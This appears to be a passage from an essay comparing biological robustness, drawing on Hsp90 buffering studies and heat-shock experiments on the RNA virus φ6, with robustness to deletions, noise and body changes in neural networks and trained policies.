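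When the mechanisms differ, it matters which kind of robustness was selected for. Selection for surviving cold winters may produce thicker fur, which does nothing against mutations. A spare copy of a gene protects against the loss of the other copy, but not necessarily against the cold. Neural networks can have spare copies too. Suppose we replace every hidden unit with two identical ones, each with half the original outgoing weight. Deleting one copy then removes only half of the original unit's contribution, but the intact network computes the same function as before, so it responds to sensor noise in the same way. Training that rewards tolerance of deletions could find this solution without improving performance on the task.

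Even Hsp90 may not protect against mutations in general. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) reviews many experiments in which blocking Hsp90 exposed the effects of hidden mutations in natural populations. But it also describes a yeast study by Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues that used new mutations, which natural selection had hardly filtered. Blocking Hsp90 reduced the differences between those strains instead of increasing them. In natural populations, selection may have already removed the mutations that Hsp90 doesn't hide, leaving many that it does.

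Like the question about policies, one virus experiment did start with robustness to internal changes, in this case mutations. McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008), in *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, took 12 clones of the virus φ6 from populations known to tolerate mutations well and 12 from populations known to tolerate them poorly. The second group was less tolerant because it had evolved with several viruses in each host cell, where one virus's working proteins can make up for another's defects, so selection for robustness was weaker.

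Both groups of viruses spent five minutes at 45°C, a stress that neither had evolved under. On average, 14.9% of the mutation-tolerant viruses survived and 13.5% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Genetic robustness therefore gave no detectable protection against a new environment. However, the test was not very sensitive. In earlier measurements on these clones, random mutations had lowered fitness by about 11% in the tolerant group and 32% in the other. Even that difference was not significant with only 12 clones per group, although it had been in the full set of 60.

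McBride and colleagues then let all 24 lineages evolve for 50 generations, with a heat shock every fifth generation. Heat survival improved significantly more in the lineages that had started out tolerant of mutations. *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6* (Goldhill, Lee and colleagues, 2014) also found that robust populations adapted faster to repeated heat shocks. If the same held for policies, a policy in a flat region would have little immediate protection when a robot's torso became heavier, but would learn to walk with the extra weight in fewer training steps.
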